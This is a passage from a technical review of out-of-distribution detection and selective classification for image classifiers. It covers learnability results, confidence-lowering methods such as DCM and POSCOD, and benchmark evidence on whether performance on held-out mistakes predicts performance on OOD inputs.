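If ID and OOD inputs never overlap and the set of possible inputs is finite, a large enough fully connected network can learn OOD detection. Digital images form a finite set, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10. In the worst case, an algorithm would have to train on most of the ID images, so this guarantee has little practical value.

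A more useful result covers a finite collection of ID distributions, each of which may appear with many OOD distributions. If the inputs are bounded, learning by error rate is possible exactly when the detectors are compatible, meaning that for each ID distribution, some detector is nearly optimal on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. The two-value example does not meet this condition because no detector can accept both values and also flag whichever one is OOD.

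Fang and colleagues also find that detection can be learned for far-OOD inputs, which they define as inputs at least some fixed distance from all ID inputs. Under further conditions, the nearest-neighbour method of Sun and colleagues approaches the best possible error rate as ID data accumulates. Fang and colleagues left open whether and when near-OOD detection can be learned.

### The joint task

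Franc and colleagues extend the impossibility result to selective classification with OOD inputs. They show in Theorem 3 that no algorithm can PAC-learn this task from ID data alone for arbitrary distributions if the class it chooses from contains two different detectors.

In the two-value example, suppose the classifier is always right on a and b, so that only accepted OOD inputs add to the objective. Let φ, the required ID coverage, and α, the weight on accepted OOD inputs, both be 0.5. If the OOD inputs are a, the best detector accepts b and rejects a, for an objective of zero. If they are b, the best detector does the reverse. For any detector, let c(a) and c(b) be the probabilities of accepting a and b. To accept half of the ID inputs, c(a) + c(b) must be at least 1. The objective is 0.5·c(a) when the OOD inputs are a and 0.5·c(b) when they are b, so it is at least 0.25 in one of the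 two cases.

This argument is more reliable than the published proof, which converts the joint task into the one Fang and colleagues studied. Their theorem assumes a fixed penalty for rejecting in-distribution inputs, but the conversion uses a penalty that changes with the distributions.

Knowing the conditional risk r exactly does not help either. In this example, r is zero at both values, and a developer could confirm this from held-out labels but still not know which value to reject.

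### A weaker goal and stronger assumptions

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, point out that detectors perform reasonably well in practice despite these negative results. They study a weaker goal, non-uniform learning, which lets the required sample size depend on the distribution, whereas uniform learning requires one sample size that works for all distributions. In the non-uniform setting, the algorithm may keep drawing ID examples until it has enough, as long as it eventually stops.

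Their far-OOD method assumes that every OOD input is more than a known distance τ from every possible ID input. The algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around each ID example and accepts only inputs that fall inside a ball. The distance assumption guarantees that no OOD input does, so the detector catches them all, which ID data alone could not ensure. The detector may still raise false alarms, but the algorithm can estimate how many by testing on fresh ID inputs, and add examples until there are few enough.

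Garov and Chaudhuri work through several other assumptions:

| Assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| They are more than a known distance τ apart | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density changes only gradually | Possible | Possible if the ID region has a known maximum width |
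| No overlap, and the ID region is convex | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
| No overlap, the ID region is convex, and ID inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum width |

"Impossible" means that no algorithm works for all domains that meet the assumption. It may still be possible for a smaller collection.

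The row on gradual change covers some near-OOD cases because it allows the ID and OOD regions to touch. If the OOD density is zero at an ID example and can rise only slowly around it, a small enough ball around the example contains few OOD inputs. If the ID density changes slowly, few ID inputs lie close to the OOD region, and the algorithm can accept inputs where it estimates a high ID density. In both cases, the algorithm must be given a limit on how fast the density can change.

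If the ID region is convex, every point between ID examples also belongs to it, so the algorithm can accept the convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them all. This can fail badly when ID inputs are concentrated on the region's boundary. Suppose 99% of them lie on a circle and the rest lie inside it. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the circle only at its corners, so it leaves out almost all of the circle and gives a false-alarm rate of at least 99%. Requiring ID inputs to have a density rules out this concentration.

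If the developer knows only that the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, ID data may be almost useless in the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a fraction p of inputs is OOD, no algorithm has an expected error below p(1 − p) in every domain. When 10% of inputs are OOD, this limit is 9%, while a detector that accepts every input has an error rate of 10%.

Their proof also refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a class suitable for ordinary learning is suitable for OOD detection if it contains a perfect detector for every domain. The counterexample is a class with a VC dimension of only 1, in which each detector accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all OOD inputs are at one unknown point, a finite set of ID examples rules out only the points it contains, which leaves infinitely many candidates.

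The positive results may require impractical amounts of data. Suppose ID inputs fill a ball of radius 10τ in ten dimensions. Covering it takes at least 10^10 balls of radius τ, because each has one ten-billionth of its volume. Network features often have hundreds of dimensions, although the features may vary much less in most of those dimensions.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties. That is plausible for far-OOD sets, but a developer can't confirm it from ID data because two of the properties, the absence of overlap and the distance τ, also depend on the OOD inputs. The other two, convexity and the ID density, concern ID inputs alone.

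### Uncertainty far from the training data

A method that measures distance can reject inputs because they are far from all ID examples. Common uncertainty measures don't necessarily do this. Ulmer and Cinà, in *Know Your Limits* (2021), study networks with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region its logits are a linear function of the input,

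z = Vx + a.

If one feature of an input grows without limit, the input eventually stays in one region. From then on, each logit rises or falls at a constant rate, given by one entry of the matrix V. For example, if a two-class network has logits 2 + 0.5t and 1 + 0.3t, where t is the feature's value, the gap between them is 1 + 0.2t. The maximum softmax probability is 0.73 at t = 0, 0.95 at t = 10 and above 0.9999 at t = 50. The uncertainty score 1 − max p_k therefore approaches zero even as the input becomes more extreme.

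Ulmer and Cinà prove that this happens for any single network whose logits all change at different rates. Their main theorem also covers ensembles and related methods that average several networks. It shows that four measures each converge to a fixed value as one feature grows: maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and mutual information, which is meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

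For an ensemble, the fixed level of uncertainty need not be low. If three of five networks become certain of one class and the other two become certain of another, the average probability of the top class settles at 0.6, and a threshold might still flag the input. Ulmer and Cinà accept that diverse ensembles could work in theory but expect them to be unreliable. In their experiments on two-dimensional artificial data, several methods had large regions of constant uncertainty far from the training points, but an ensemble trained to be diverse showed less of this.

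The theorem assumes that, for each network involved, V has no zero entries in the final region. A zero entry can arise, for example, if a decision boundary runs parallel to the growing feature. In one of Ulmer and Cinà's two-dimensional plots, V had a zero entry for about 6% of points. The theorem also covers changes to only one feature at a time, and it does not cover features with discrete values. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether it extends to GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Pixel values have an upper limit, so for images the result describes a tendency and doesn't prove that detection will fail.

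### What an unlabelled mixture adds

A developer may be able to record unlabelled inputs while the classifier is in use. If some of these inputs are OOD, the developer can use them to answer questions that can't be answered from ID data alone. In the two-value example, if half of the recorded inputs are OOD, three quarters will have the OOD value, and that value will be the majority in a sample of 20 about 99% of the time.

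Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, use such a mixture to retrain the classifier. Their method, DCM, starts from a trained network and continues training with the loss

(average of −log f_y(x) over labelled examples) + λ·(average of −(1/K) Σ_k log f_k(x′) over auxiliary examples),

where f_k is the softmax probability of class k, y is the true class and K is the number of classes. The added term is smallest when every class gets the same probability, so it lowers confidence on the auxiliary examples. Choi and colleagues set λ to 0.5.

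For OOD detection, the auxiliary examples are the unlabelled mixture. It may seem harmful to lower confidence on the ID inputs in it, but the ordinary loss pulls the other way. If an ID input counts equally in both terms, the best output gives its true class a probability of

(1 + λ/K)/(1 + λ),

which is 0.7 for ten classes. On an OOD input only the added term applies, so the best output gives each class 0.1. A threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.7 would separate the two.

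Their Proposition 4.2 guarantees that, if the training loss is close enough to its minimum, every input near an ID example in the mixture gets a higher maximum softmax probability than every input near an OOD example. It assumes that the ID and OOD inputs in the mixture have separate neighbourhoods, that the labels contain no noise and that the network's output changes smoothly. The detailed proof also assumes that the ID inputs in the mixture appear in the training set.

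The requirement on the loss is strict. With ten classes and 5,000 auxiliary examples, the bound in the proof requires a loss within about 0.00004 of the minimum. The guarantee also covers only test inputs near the auxiliary examples, so the mixture has to resemble the unknown inputs that arrive later. Withheld classes could serve as auxiliary data only if they also resemble those inputs.

Choi and colleagues tested DCM on four OOD sets per ID dataset. They report the share of ID images flagged as OOD when the threshold catches 95% of OOD images. They compare DCM with methods including Outlier Exposure, which lowers confidence on a fixed collection of outside images.

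| Method | CIFAR-10, ID images flagged (%) | CIFAR-100, ID images flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 30.9 | 72.1 |
| Outlier Exposure | 6.6 | 59.4 |
| DCM, maximum softmax probability | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| DCM, best of three scores | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The improvement is very large, but DCM was trained on unlabelled images from the same OOD sets it was tested on. It also reduced accuracy on ID images, from 94.7% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.9% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100.

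The benefit was smaller for near-OOD inputs. When half of CIFAR-10's classes were ID and the other half OOD, DCM raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability from 75.7% to 81.2%. With CIFAR-100 split the same way, the AUROC fell from 75.4% to 74.3% and ID accuracy from 78.3% to 71.8%. Similar classes may not have the separate neighbourhoods that the proposition assumes.

### Lowering confidence on held-out mistakes

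Choi and colleagues do not need a mixture for selective classification. They use the classifier's mistakes on held-out data as auxiliary examples and add the correctly classified held-out examples to the training set. The proposition does not cover this version, and mistakes often lie close to correct predictions.

The next table gives percentage accuracy on the 90% of test images with the highest confidence. Ordinary fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because it uses the same held-out labels without lowering confidence on mistakes.

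| Test images | Original network | Ordinary fine-tuning | DCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 59.6 | 61.9 | 64.1 |
| Tissue samples, same hospitals | 92.0 | 99.7 | 98.6 |
| Tissue samples, new hospitals | 70.4 | 75.4 | 82.5 |
| Satellite images, same years | 62.6 | 64.0 | 64.2 |
| Satellite images, later years | 55.2 | 56.0 | 56.2 |

DCM did better than fine-tuning on corrupted images and on tissue samples from new hospitals, worse on ID images from the first two datasets, and about the same on satellite images. Some of the gain came from better classification. On those tissue samples, accuracy over all images was 78.7% with DCM and 72.8% with fine-tuning. All of these shifts keep the original classes, so the experiment doesn't show whether lowering confidence on mistakes would help detect new classes.

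### Estimating the likelihood ratio from a mixture

Franc and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and use the mixture to estimate g, which they need for their optimal weighted sum of r and g. Their method is called POSCOD. It trains a second model, on the classifier's features, to tell m known ID inputs from n inputs in the mixture. If a share q of the mixture is OOD, the odds that an input x came from the mixture are

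odds(x) = (n/m)·[1 − q + q·g(x)].

Solving for g gives

g(x) = [(m/n)·odds(x) − (1 − q)] / q.

In the three-region example, with q = 0.5 and samples of equal size, the odds are 0.56 for A, 0.83 for B and 8.5 for C. The formula converts these odds back to the original values of g, which are 0.125, 0.67 and 16.

The odds can never fall below (n/m)(1 − q), because the mixture also contains ID inputs. An ordinary logistic model allows them to fall to zero, so POSCOD adds a constant a to it:

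P(x came from the ID sample) = 1 / (1 + a + exp(θ·f(x) + b)).

Here f(x) is the feature vector, and training chooses θ, b and a. Since a should equal (n/m)(1 − q), the fitted a also gives an estimate of q. The model is exact if the ID and OOD features are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix, but it may fit well enough in other cases.

The method also assumes that the OOD distribution isn't partly made up of the ID distribution. Otherwise the mixture does not determine q. The three-region example violates this assumption, since g is at least 0.125 everywhere. One could describe the same mixture as 44% OOD instead of 50%, with g values of 0, 0.62 and 18. This would not change the ranking by g, which follows the odds whatever q is, but g would count about 14% more relative to r in the weighted sum.

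Franc and colleagues tested POSCOD on ImageNet with mixtures that were half OOD. The table gives their objective in per cent (lower is better), averaged over all ID coverages with α = 0.5.

| Method | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Texture | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 17.47 | 13.59 | 9.35 | 12.15 | 11.05 |
| Best existing method in their main comparison | 16.99 | 12.96 | 6.76 | 6.95 | 8.66 |
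| POSCOD | 6.37 | 7.44 | 4.16 | 4.38 | 6.48 |
| Weighted sum with g learned from labelled OOD images | 6.10 | 8.05 | 4.35 | 4.48 | 7.37 |

POSCOD did better than the existing methods on every set and about as well as the same sum with g learned from labelled OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, how closely the mixture matched labelled OOD images depended on the OOD set. On handwritten digits, both reduced the objective from 15.06 to 3.10. On CIFAR-10 images, which are much harder to tell from CIFAR-100, the mixture reduced it only from 13.86 to 13.13, whereas labelled OOD images reduced it to 7.56.

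In these experiments too, the mixture and the test images came from the same OOD dataset. The share of OOD inputs can change later without affecting the objective, but the estimate of g may be wrong if a different kind of OOD input arrives. Lee and Kang found large performance losses from such changes in detectors that fit a weight to every feature, as POSCOD does.

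## Whether results on held-out mistakes predict results on out-of-distribution inputs

The score that best detects held-out mistakes may also best detect OOD inputs, but no theorem guarantees this. A developer choosing between scores needs agreement in ranking, so that the best score on mistakes is also the best on OOD inputs. Estimating how many OOD inputs will go undetected requires agreement in absolute performance, so that an AUROC of 0.9 on mistakes means roughly 0.9 on OOD inputs. Benchmarks give some evidence on both kinds of agreement.

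### Fourteen methods on images with many human labels

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) ranks fourteen uncertainty methods on several tasks. One task is selective prediction, in which the system abstains on some inputs and is scored by its average loss on the rest. If the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction, this is misclassification detection measured by the AURC. The main results instead use log loss (negative log-likelihood), which also penalizes correct predictions made with low confidence.

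Another task measures regret, the excess error over the best possible predictor. Let T(x) be the model's average loss over the labels that x might have, and A(x) the average loss of a predictor that knows the true label probabilities. The regret is

E(x) = T(x) − A(x).

Ordinary datasets give one label per input, so they don't show these probabilities. CIFAR-10H provides about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues treat the share of people who chose each label as its true probability.

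Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one image, and the classifier gives each a probability of 0.5. The log loss is 0.69, but no predictor could do better, so the regret is zero. Everyone calls a second image a cat, but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so the loss is 0.60, all of it regret. A system should reject the first image before the second to lower the average loss, but the second before the first to lower the average regret.

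For both tasks, the researchers rescale the area under the curve so that 0 is the best possible ordering and 1 is a random one. For OOD detection they use AUROC, with CIFAR-100 as the near-OOD set and digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as the far-OOD sets. They also test active learning, choosing the inputs whose labels will most improve the next version of the model. The table gives the Spearman correlation between the rankings of the fourteen methods on each pair of tasks, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means unrelated rankings.

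| | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Selective prediction | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-OOD | 0.92 | | | |
| Selective prediction | 0.30 | 0.12 | | |
| Regret | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.96 | |
| Active learning | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Noise in training does not explain the low correlations. When the researchers retrained the networks from different random seeds, the rankings on each task correlated at about 0.9 between seeds. With only fourteen methods, though, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.30 runs from roughly −0.3 to 0.7, which rules out close agreement but not moderate agreement.

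Some of the agreement between selective prediction and OOD detection also comes from a single method. NatPN, which predicts a distribution over the class probabilities, came last on both, with a near-OOD AUROC of only 0.26. Without NatPN, the correlation between the two tasks falls to 0.12 for near-OOD inputs and −0.10 for far-OOD inputs.

Paplhám and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight smaller image collections from fields such as microscopy and tree identification. The correlation between selective prediction and OOD detection ranged from −0.25 to 0.44, with a median of 0.14. On a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, the correlation was 0.74 for near-OOD images, such as drawings and dolls, and 0.41 for scenes and objects. Of these correlations, only the 0.74 differs significantly from zero.

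On CIFAR-10H, regret tracked OOD detection slightly worse than the total loss did, even though regret measures what the model has failed to learn. Regret's close agreement with selective prediction on this dataset is largely a property of the data, because regret made up about 69% of the total loss and the two ranked the images almost identically. On one of the tree collections, where regret made up only 23% of the total loss for networks trained on the full spread of human labels, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.25.

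DDU, which measures how rare an input's features are among the training features, shows how much results on held-out mistakes and OOD inputs can differ. On the eight smaller collections, it had the highest average OOD AUROC, 0.92, but on six of them it was worse than a random ordering at choosing which predictions to reject. A developer who tested DDU on held-out data would therefore have had good reason to discard it, even though it was the best OOD detector in the comparison.

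Two features of the design may exaggerate the disagreement. First, most of the methods train their own network, and the networks' accuracy ranged from 89% to 96%. The more accurate networks tended to do better on far-OOD inputs (a correlation of 0.47) but worse on selective prediction (−0.33). A developer who already has a trained network would choose only among methods that don't retrain it, so accuracy would not vary.

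Second, the researchers scored each method by its estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which may not be its best predictor of mistakes. This matters most when the loss only counts mistakes. With that loss, a Laplace approximation of the last layer had a rescaled area of 0.98 using its epistemic estimate, which is close to random, and 0.32 using its aleatoric estimate. Under log loss, the two estimates gave almost the same result for this method, so the log-loss correlations are probably the better evidence, although log loss is less closely related to misclassification detection.

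### Several scores on one network

*Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) avoids the first problem by keeping the network fixed. Xia and Bouganis trained a ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet classes and computed two kinds of AUROC for each score, one for separating mistakes from correct predictions and one for separating OOD inputs from the same correct predictions. The two AUROCs would therefore be equal if OOD inputs scored exactly like mistakes.

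The table compares three of the scores. The energy score is −log Σ_k exp(z_k), a smooth version of the maximum logit score. ViM adds Residual to the energy score. Residual is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the ID data. The figures are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Positives | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | ViM |
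|---|---|---|---|
| ID mistakes | 90.4 | 82.1 | 80.6 |
| Similar ImageNet classes (near-OOD) | 85.6 | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| iNaturalist | 94.2 | 94.1 | 90.1 |
| Textures | 92.9 | 95.4 | 98.5 |
| Random noise | 89.3 | 94.9 | 99.8 |
| Average of nine OOD sets | 91.0 | 92.1 | 92.3 |

Averaged over the OOD sets, the ranking of the scores is exactly the reverse of their ranking on mistakes, but the ranking differs between sets. On the similar ImageNet classes, which are the hardest to detect for most scores, it is the same as on mistakes. It is also the same on iNaturalist, though the first two scores are barely apart. On textures and noise, it is reversed by a wide margin.

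Agreement in absolute performance also depends on the score. For maximum softmax probability, the figure for mistakes is within a point of the OOD average, which fits the finding in *A noisy elephant in the room* that many detectors confuse mistakes with OOD inputs. For energy and ViM, the figure for mistakes underestimates the OOD average by 10 and 12 points. Even for maximum softmax probability, results on single OOD sets ranged from 83.3 to 95.8, so a developer could not have used the figure for mistakes to reliably predict the result on any one set.

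Xia and Bouganis attribute the difference in how well the scores detect mistakes to how classifiers are trained. Training makes the softmax output approximate the probability of each label given the input, which determines how likely a prediction is to be right. Scores that bypass the softmax step lose some of that information but gain information about how unusual the input is.

With iNaturalist as the OOD data, energy did better than maximum softmax probability in the usual test, which compares OOD inputs with all ID inputs. The two did equally well when the ID inputs were limited to those the model classified correctly. Energy's advantage came from giving ID mistakes lower uncertainty, as did the maximum logit's advantage on the ImageNet-OOD images.

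### Adding a second score without losing the first

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to add information about OOD inputs without harming misclassification detection. In the notation used here, it combines maximum softmax probability with a second uncertainty score v(x):

(1 − max p_k) · [1 + exp((v(x) − μ − 3σ)/σ)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of v on ID data. For an input with a typical v, the factor in square brackets is 1.05, so the softmax score decides almost alone. Three standard deviations above the mean, the factor is 2, and six standard deviations above, it is about 21.

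Suppose a classifier gives an input a top probability of 0.95. The combined score is 0.05 if v is typical and 1.05 if v is six standard deviations above its mean. The latter is about twice the score of an input with a typical v and a top probability of 0.5. The combination therefore overrides a confident prediction only when v is far outside its usual range.

With Residual as the second score, SIRC raised the average OOD AUROC from 91.0 to 92.6. Most of the gain came from a few sets. At a threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions, the share of random noise images accepted fell from 57% to 11%. The AUROC did not improve on the similar ImageNet classes. The AUROC on ID mistakes fell by less than 0.2 points.

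Setting μ and σ requires only ID data, but choosing v is harder. Residual alone had an AUROC of 47.6 on ID mistakes, slightly worse than chance, so a developer who judged it by held-out mistakes would have rejected it. A developer can use held-out data to confirm that adding Residual does little harm to misclassification detection, but not to find out whether it helps with OOD inputs, because a useless second score could pass the same check.

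### Broader comparisons of detectors

Jaeger and colleagues argued for joint testing in 2022. They observed that misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and predictive uncertainty shared a goal, but that researchers in each field used their own tests and mostly compared their methods with others from the same field. For example, DeVries and Taylor's learned confidence had never been compared directly with two closely related methods from the other fields.

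Their benchmark ran the same tests on scores from all four fields. The tests covered ordinary ID mistakes, 15 kinds of image corruption at five strengths, new subclasses of known classes, and entirely new classes. Some of the new classes came from other datasets. Others were withheld from training, including a random 40% of the classes in a set of wildlife photographs.

Maximum softmax probability performed best overall. This is encouraging for a developer who has only held-out mistakes, since that score also tends to do well on them. But the overall result depends on the mix of tests. Corrupted images and new subclasses keep their original labels, so in those tests the detector still has to tell wrong predictions from right ones.

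In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) followed the same protocol with more scores. They also used CLIP to measure how far each OOD set was from the ID data, and separated the results into near, middle and far groups. These groups differ from those of other benchmarks. For example, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, images of house numbers are in the middle group, but OpenOOD counts them as far-OOD.

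The study tested a convolutional network trained from scratch and a vision transformer fine-tuned from a large pre-trained model, each on four ID datasets. For the OOD tests, it excluded ID inputs that the model misclassified, as that protocol requires. It then looked for groups of scores that were statistically tied for best. The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in those groups.

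| Inputs to detect | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| ID mistakes | Maximum softmax probability, generalized entropy | Maximum softmax probability, several entropy scores |
| Near-OOD | Energy, maximum logit, nearest-neighbour guidance | Gradient norm, kernel PCA error |
| Middle and far-OOD | Class-typical matching, distance to the decision boundary, nearest-neighbour guidance | Gradient norm, kernel PCA error |

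Class-typical matching compares the direction of an input's features with that of each class mean. The gradient norm measures how large the gradient with respect to the network's parameters is for that input. Kernel PCA error measures how poorly a compact model of the in-distribution features reconstructs the input's features.

On both networks, a developer who selected a score by its performance on held-out mistakes would have chosen a softmax-based one. That choice probably does more harm as inputs get further from the training data, since the groups of tied scores were largest for near-OOD inputs, where the choice mattered least, and tended to shrink under stronger shifts. The transformer results also show that the right alternative depends on the network, so developers can't safely assume that a geometric score is better for far-OOD inputs.

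Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the pattern by neural collapse, a tendency of networks late in training to map all examples of a class to nearly the same feature vector, with the class means spread at equal angles. ID features then point almost exactly towards a class mean, while OOD features may fall between the means. Their convolutional network came close to this state on Tiny ImageNet, where class-typical matching did especially well. The transformer was further from collapse, and matching to class means helped less.

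This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on comparing a few networks after the fact. The two types of network also differ in architecture and pre-training, and no experiment varied the degree of collapse while holding these fixed.

### A choice that partly carries over

In the same comparison, results on held-out mistakes predicted OOD results fairly well for Monte Carlo dropout. This method switches off random parts of the network in repeated runs, 50 in this study, and averages the outputs. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report the best AUGRC they reached with and without it, on ID mistakes and on eight OOD sets for each ID dataset.

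| ID dataset | Better on ID mistakes | OOD sets with the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | Without dropout | 7 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 grouped into superclasses | With dropout | 4 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | With dropout | 4 of 8 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | With dropout | 8 of 8 |

Choosing by results on in-distribution mistakes would have given the better result in 23 of 32 cases, but in the two middle rows it did no better than chance. Each figure is also the best result from many combinations of score and training method, selected using the test results, so a developer who had to fix the combination in advance might see less agreement.

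A developer cannot predict the level of AUGRC on OOD sets from its level on ID mistakes without knowing how common OOD inputs will be. For CIFAR-10, the best value was 3.9 thousandths on ID mistakes and between 88 and 287 thousandths on the OOD sets. Most of that gap arises because AUGRC counts every accepted OOD input as an error, not because the OOD inputs are hard to detect. If half of the inputs are OOD, even a perfect ranking has an AUGRC of 125 thousandths.

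### Testing on ID and OOD inputs together

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* proposes measures for a test set that pools ID and OOD inputs, where the system should accept only the ID inputs it classifies correctly. The system accepts an input only if an OOD score and a misclassification score each pass their own threshold, whereas SIRC merges two scores into one number.

For any pair of thresholds, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are correct ID predictions. Recall is the number of accepted correct predictions divided by the number of all ID inputs, so it can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. The usual F1 score, which balances the two, becomes

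F1 = 2 · (accepted correct predictions) / (accepted inputs + all ID inputs).

DS-F1, where DS stands for "double scoring", is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. DS-AURC uses the pooled selective risk, which counts both accepted mistakes and accepted OOD inputs as errors. It takes the lowest risk that any pair of thresholds achieves at each level of ID coverage, then averages these risks over coverage.

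For example, suppose a test set contains 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD inputs, and the system accepts 700 correct predictions, 50 mistakes and 150 OOD inputs. The F1 is 1,400/1,900, or 0.74. If the set had 9,000 OOD inputs instead and the system accepted the same share, the F1 would be 1,400/3,100, or 0.45. Pooled results are therefore comparable only when the mix of inputs is the same. The paper reports higher DS-F1 for near-OOD than for far-OOD sets on CIFAR-100, but this alone does not show that the near-OOD images were easier to detect.

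The motivating example compares two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix raised accuracy slightly, from 77.3% to 77.8%. It also improved the detection of handwritten digits as OOD inputs but worsened AURC on ID data, so the choice of network would have depended on whether the test used mistakes or OOD inputs.

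The pooled measures favoured ordinary training in this example, which paired maximum softmax probability with an OOD score called KLM, but the result depends on which two scores are paired. In the paper's wider results for far-OOD sets, ordinary training again did better with KLM, with a DS-F1 of 57.1 against 55.9 for CutMix. When nearest-neighbour distance replaced KLM, CutMix did better, by 59.8 to 58.3.

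### Near-OOD and far-OOD gains

The next table compares maximum softmax probability alone with the best double-scoring combination on each measure, to show how much a second score can add. AURC and DS-AURC are in thousandths.

| ID data and OOD sets | F1, softmax alone | Best DS-F1 | AURC, softmax alone | Best DS-AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, near-OOD | 67.4 | 67.7 | 203 | 196 |
| CIFAR-100, far-OOD | 57.0 | 59.2 | 368 | 313 |
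| ImageNet, near-OOD | 70.6 | 70.7 | 241 | 226 |
| ImageNet, far-OOD | 79.1 | 79.6 | 98 | 77 |

The second score lowered the risk measure by 3% and 6% on near-OOD sets and by 15% and 21% on far-OOD sets. For near-OOD inputs, a developer who used only the softmax score would have done almost as well as with the other available scores, though the softmax score may still have detected those inputs poorly.

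On CIFAR-100, Gram was the most useful score to combine with another score for far-OOD inputs. Used alone on the same pooled data, it had the worst F1 and AURC of all the scores tested. As with Residual in SIRC, its performance alone poorly predicted how much it could help in combination. On ImageNet, however, adding Gram improved almost nothing.

These gains are probably overestimates, because the search for thresholds uses the test labels, including which inputs are OOD. The search also can't make two thresholds look worse than one, since it can always set the second so that it rejects nothing. If the exact conditional risk and likelihood ratio were known, a threshold on their weighted sum would do at least as well as any pair of thresholds. Double scoring is therefore less an ideal rule than a practical way to combine scores on unrelated scales.

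In one experiment, the researchers chose the thresholds on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 images as OOD inputs, then tested them on CIFAR-100 with handwritten digits as OOD inputs.

| Scores used | F1 with the chosen thresholds | Best possible F1 on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The ranking stayed the same when the OOD set changed, but the levels did not. Adding ReAct to the softmax score improved it by 1.6 points with the chosen thresholds, and would have improved it by another 5.9 points with thresholds suited to the digits. This developer also had some real OOD images to tune on, which a developer with only held-out data would not have.

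### Training methods chosen for detecting mistakes

A developer may also use held-out mistakes to choose how to train the network. SURE, a training recipe designed for misclassification detection, combines image mixing, several optimization techniques and a loss term that rewards ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* tests SURE on pooled data, here using only maximum softmax probability as the score.

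| Training on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | F1, near-OOD | F1, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.3 | 67.4 | 57.0 |
| SURE | 80.6 | 68.1 | 53.1 |
| SURE without its special classifier layer and ranking loss | 80.7 | 69.0 | 57.6 |
| SURE+ | 81.7 | 70.7 | 61.4 |

SURE made the classifier more accurate and slightly improved the near-OOD result, but the far-OOD result fell by four points. Part of the near-OOD gain reflects the higher accuracy, since correct predictions raise F1. Removing the two components that SURE added to make confidence reliable brought the far-OOD result back above that of ordinary training. SURE+, the paper's own recipe, also mixes training images with artificial patterns, and the step that introduced this change raised the far-OOD result by more than four points.

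The far-OOD results were also less stable. Changing how the network's parameters were averaged shifted accuracy and the near-OOD result by at most half a point, but lowered the far-OOD F1 from 57.6 to 54.5. Recomputing the network's normalization statistics then raised it to 57.3. A developer who tested only on held-out ID data would have had little indication of either change in far-OOD F1.

SURE did no such damage on ImageNet. Fine-tuning a large pre-trained transformer with it raised F1 from 75.4 to 76.6 on near-OOD sets and from 84.4 to 85.4 on far-OOD sets. The two experiments differ in dataset, architecture and pre-training, so they do not show which of these made the improvement carry over.
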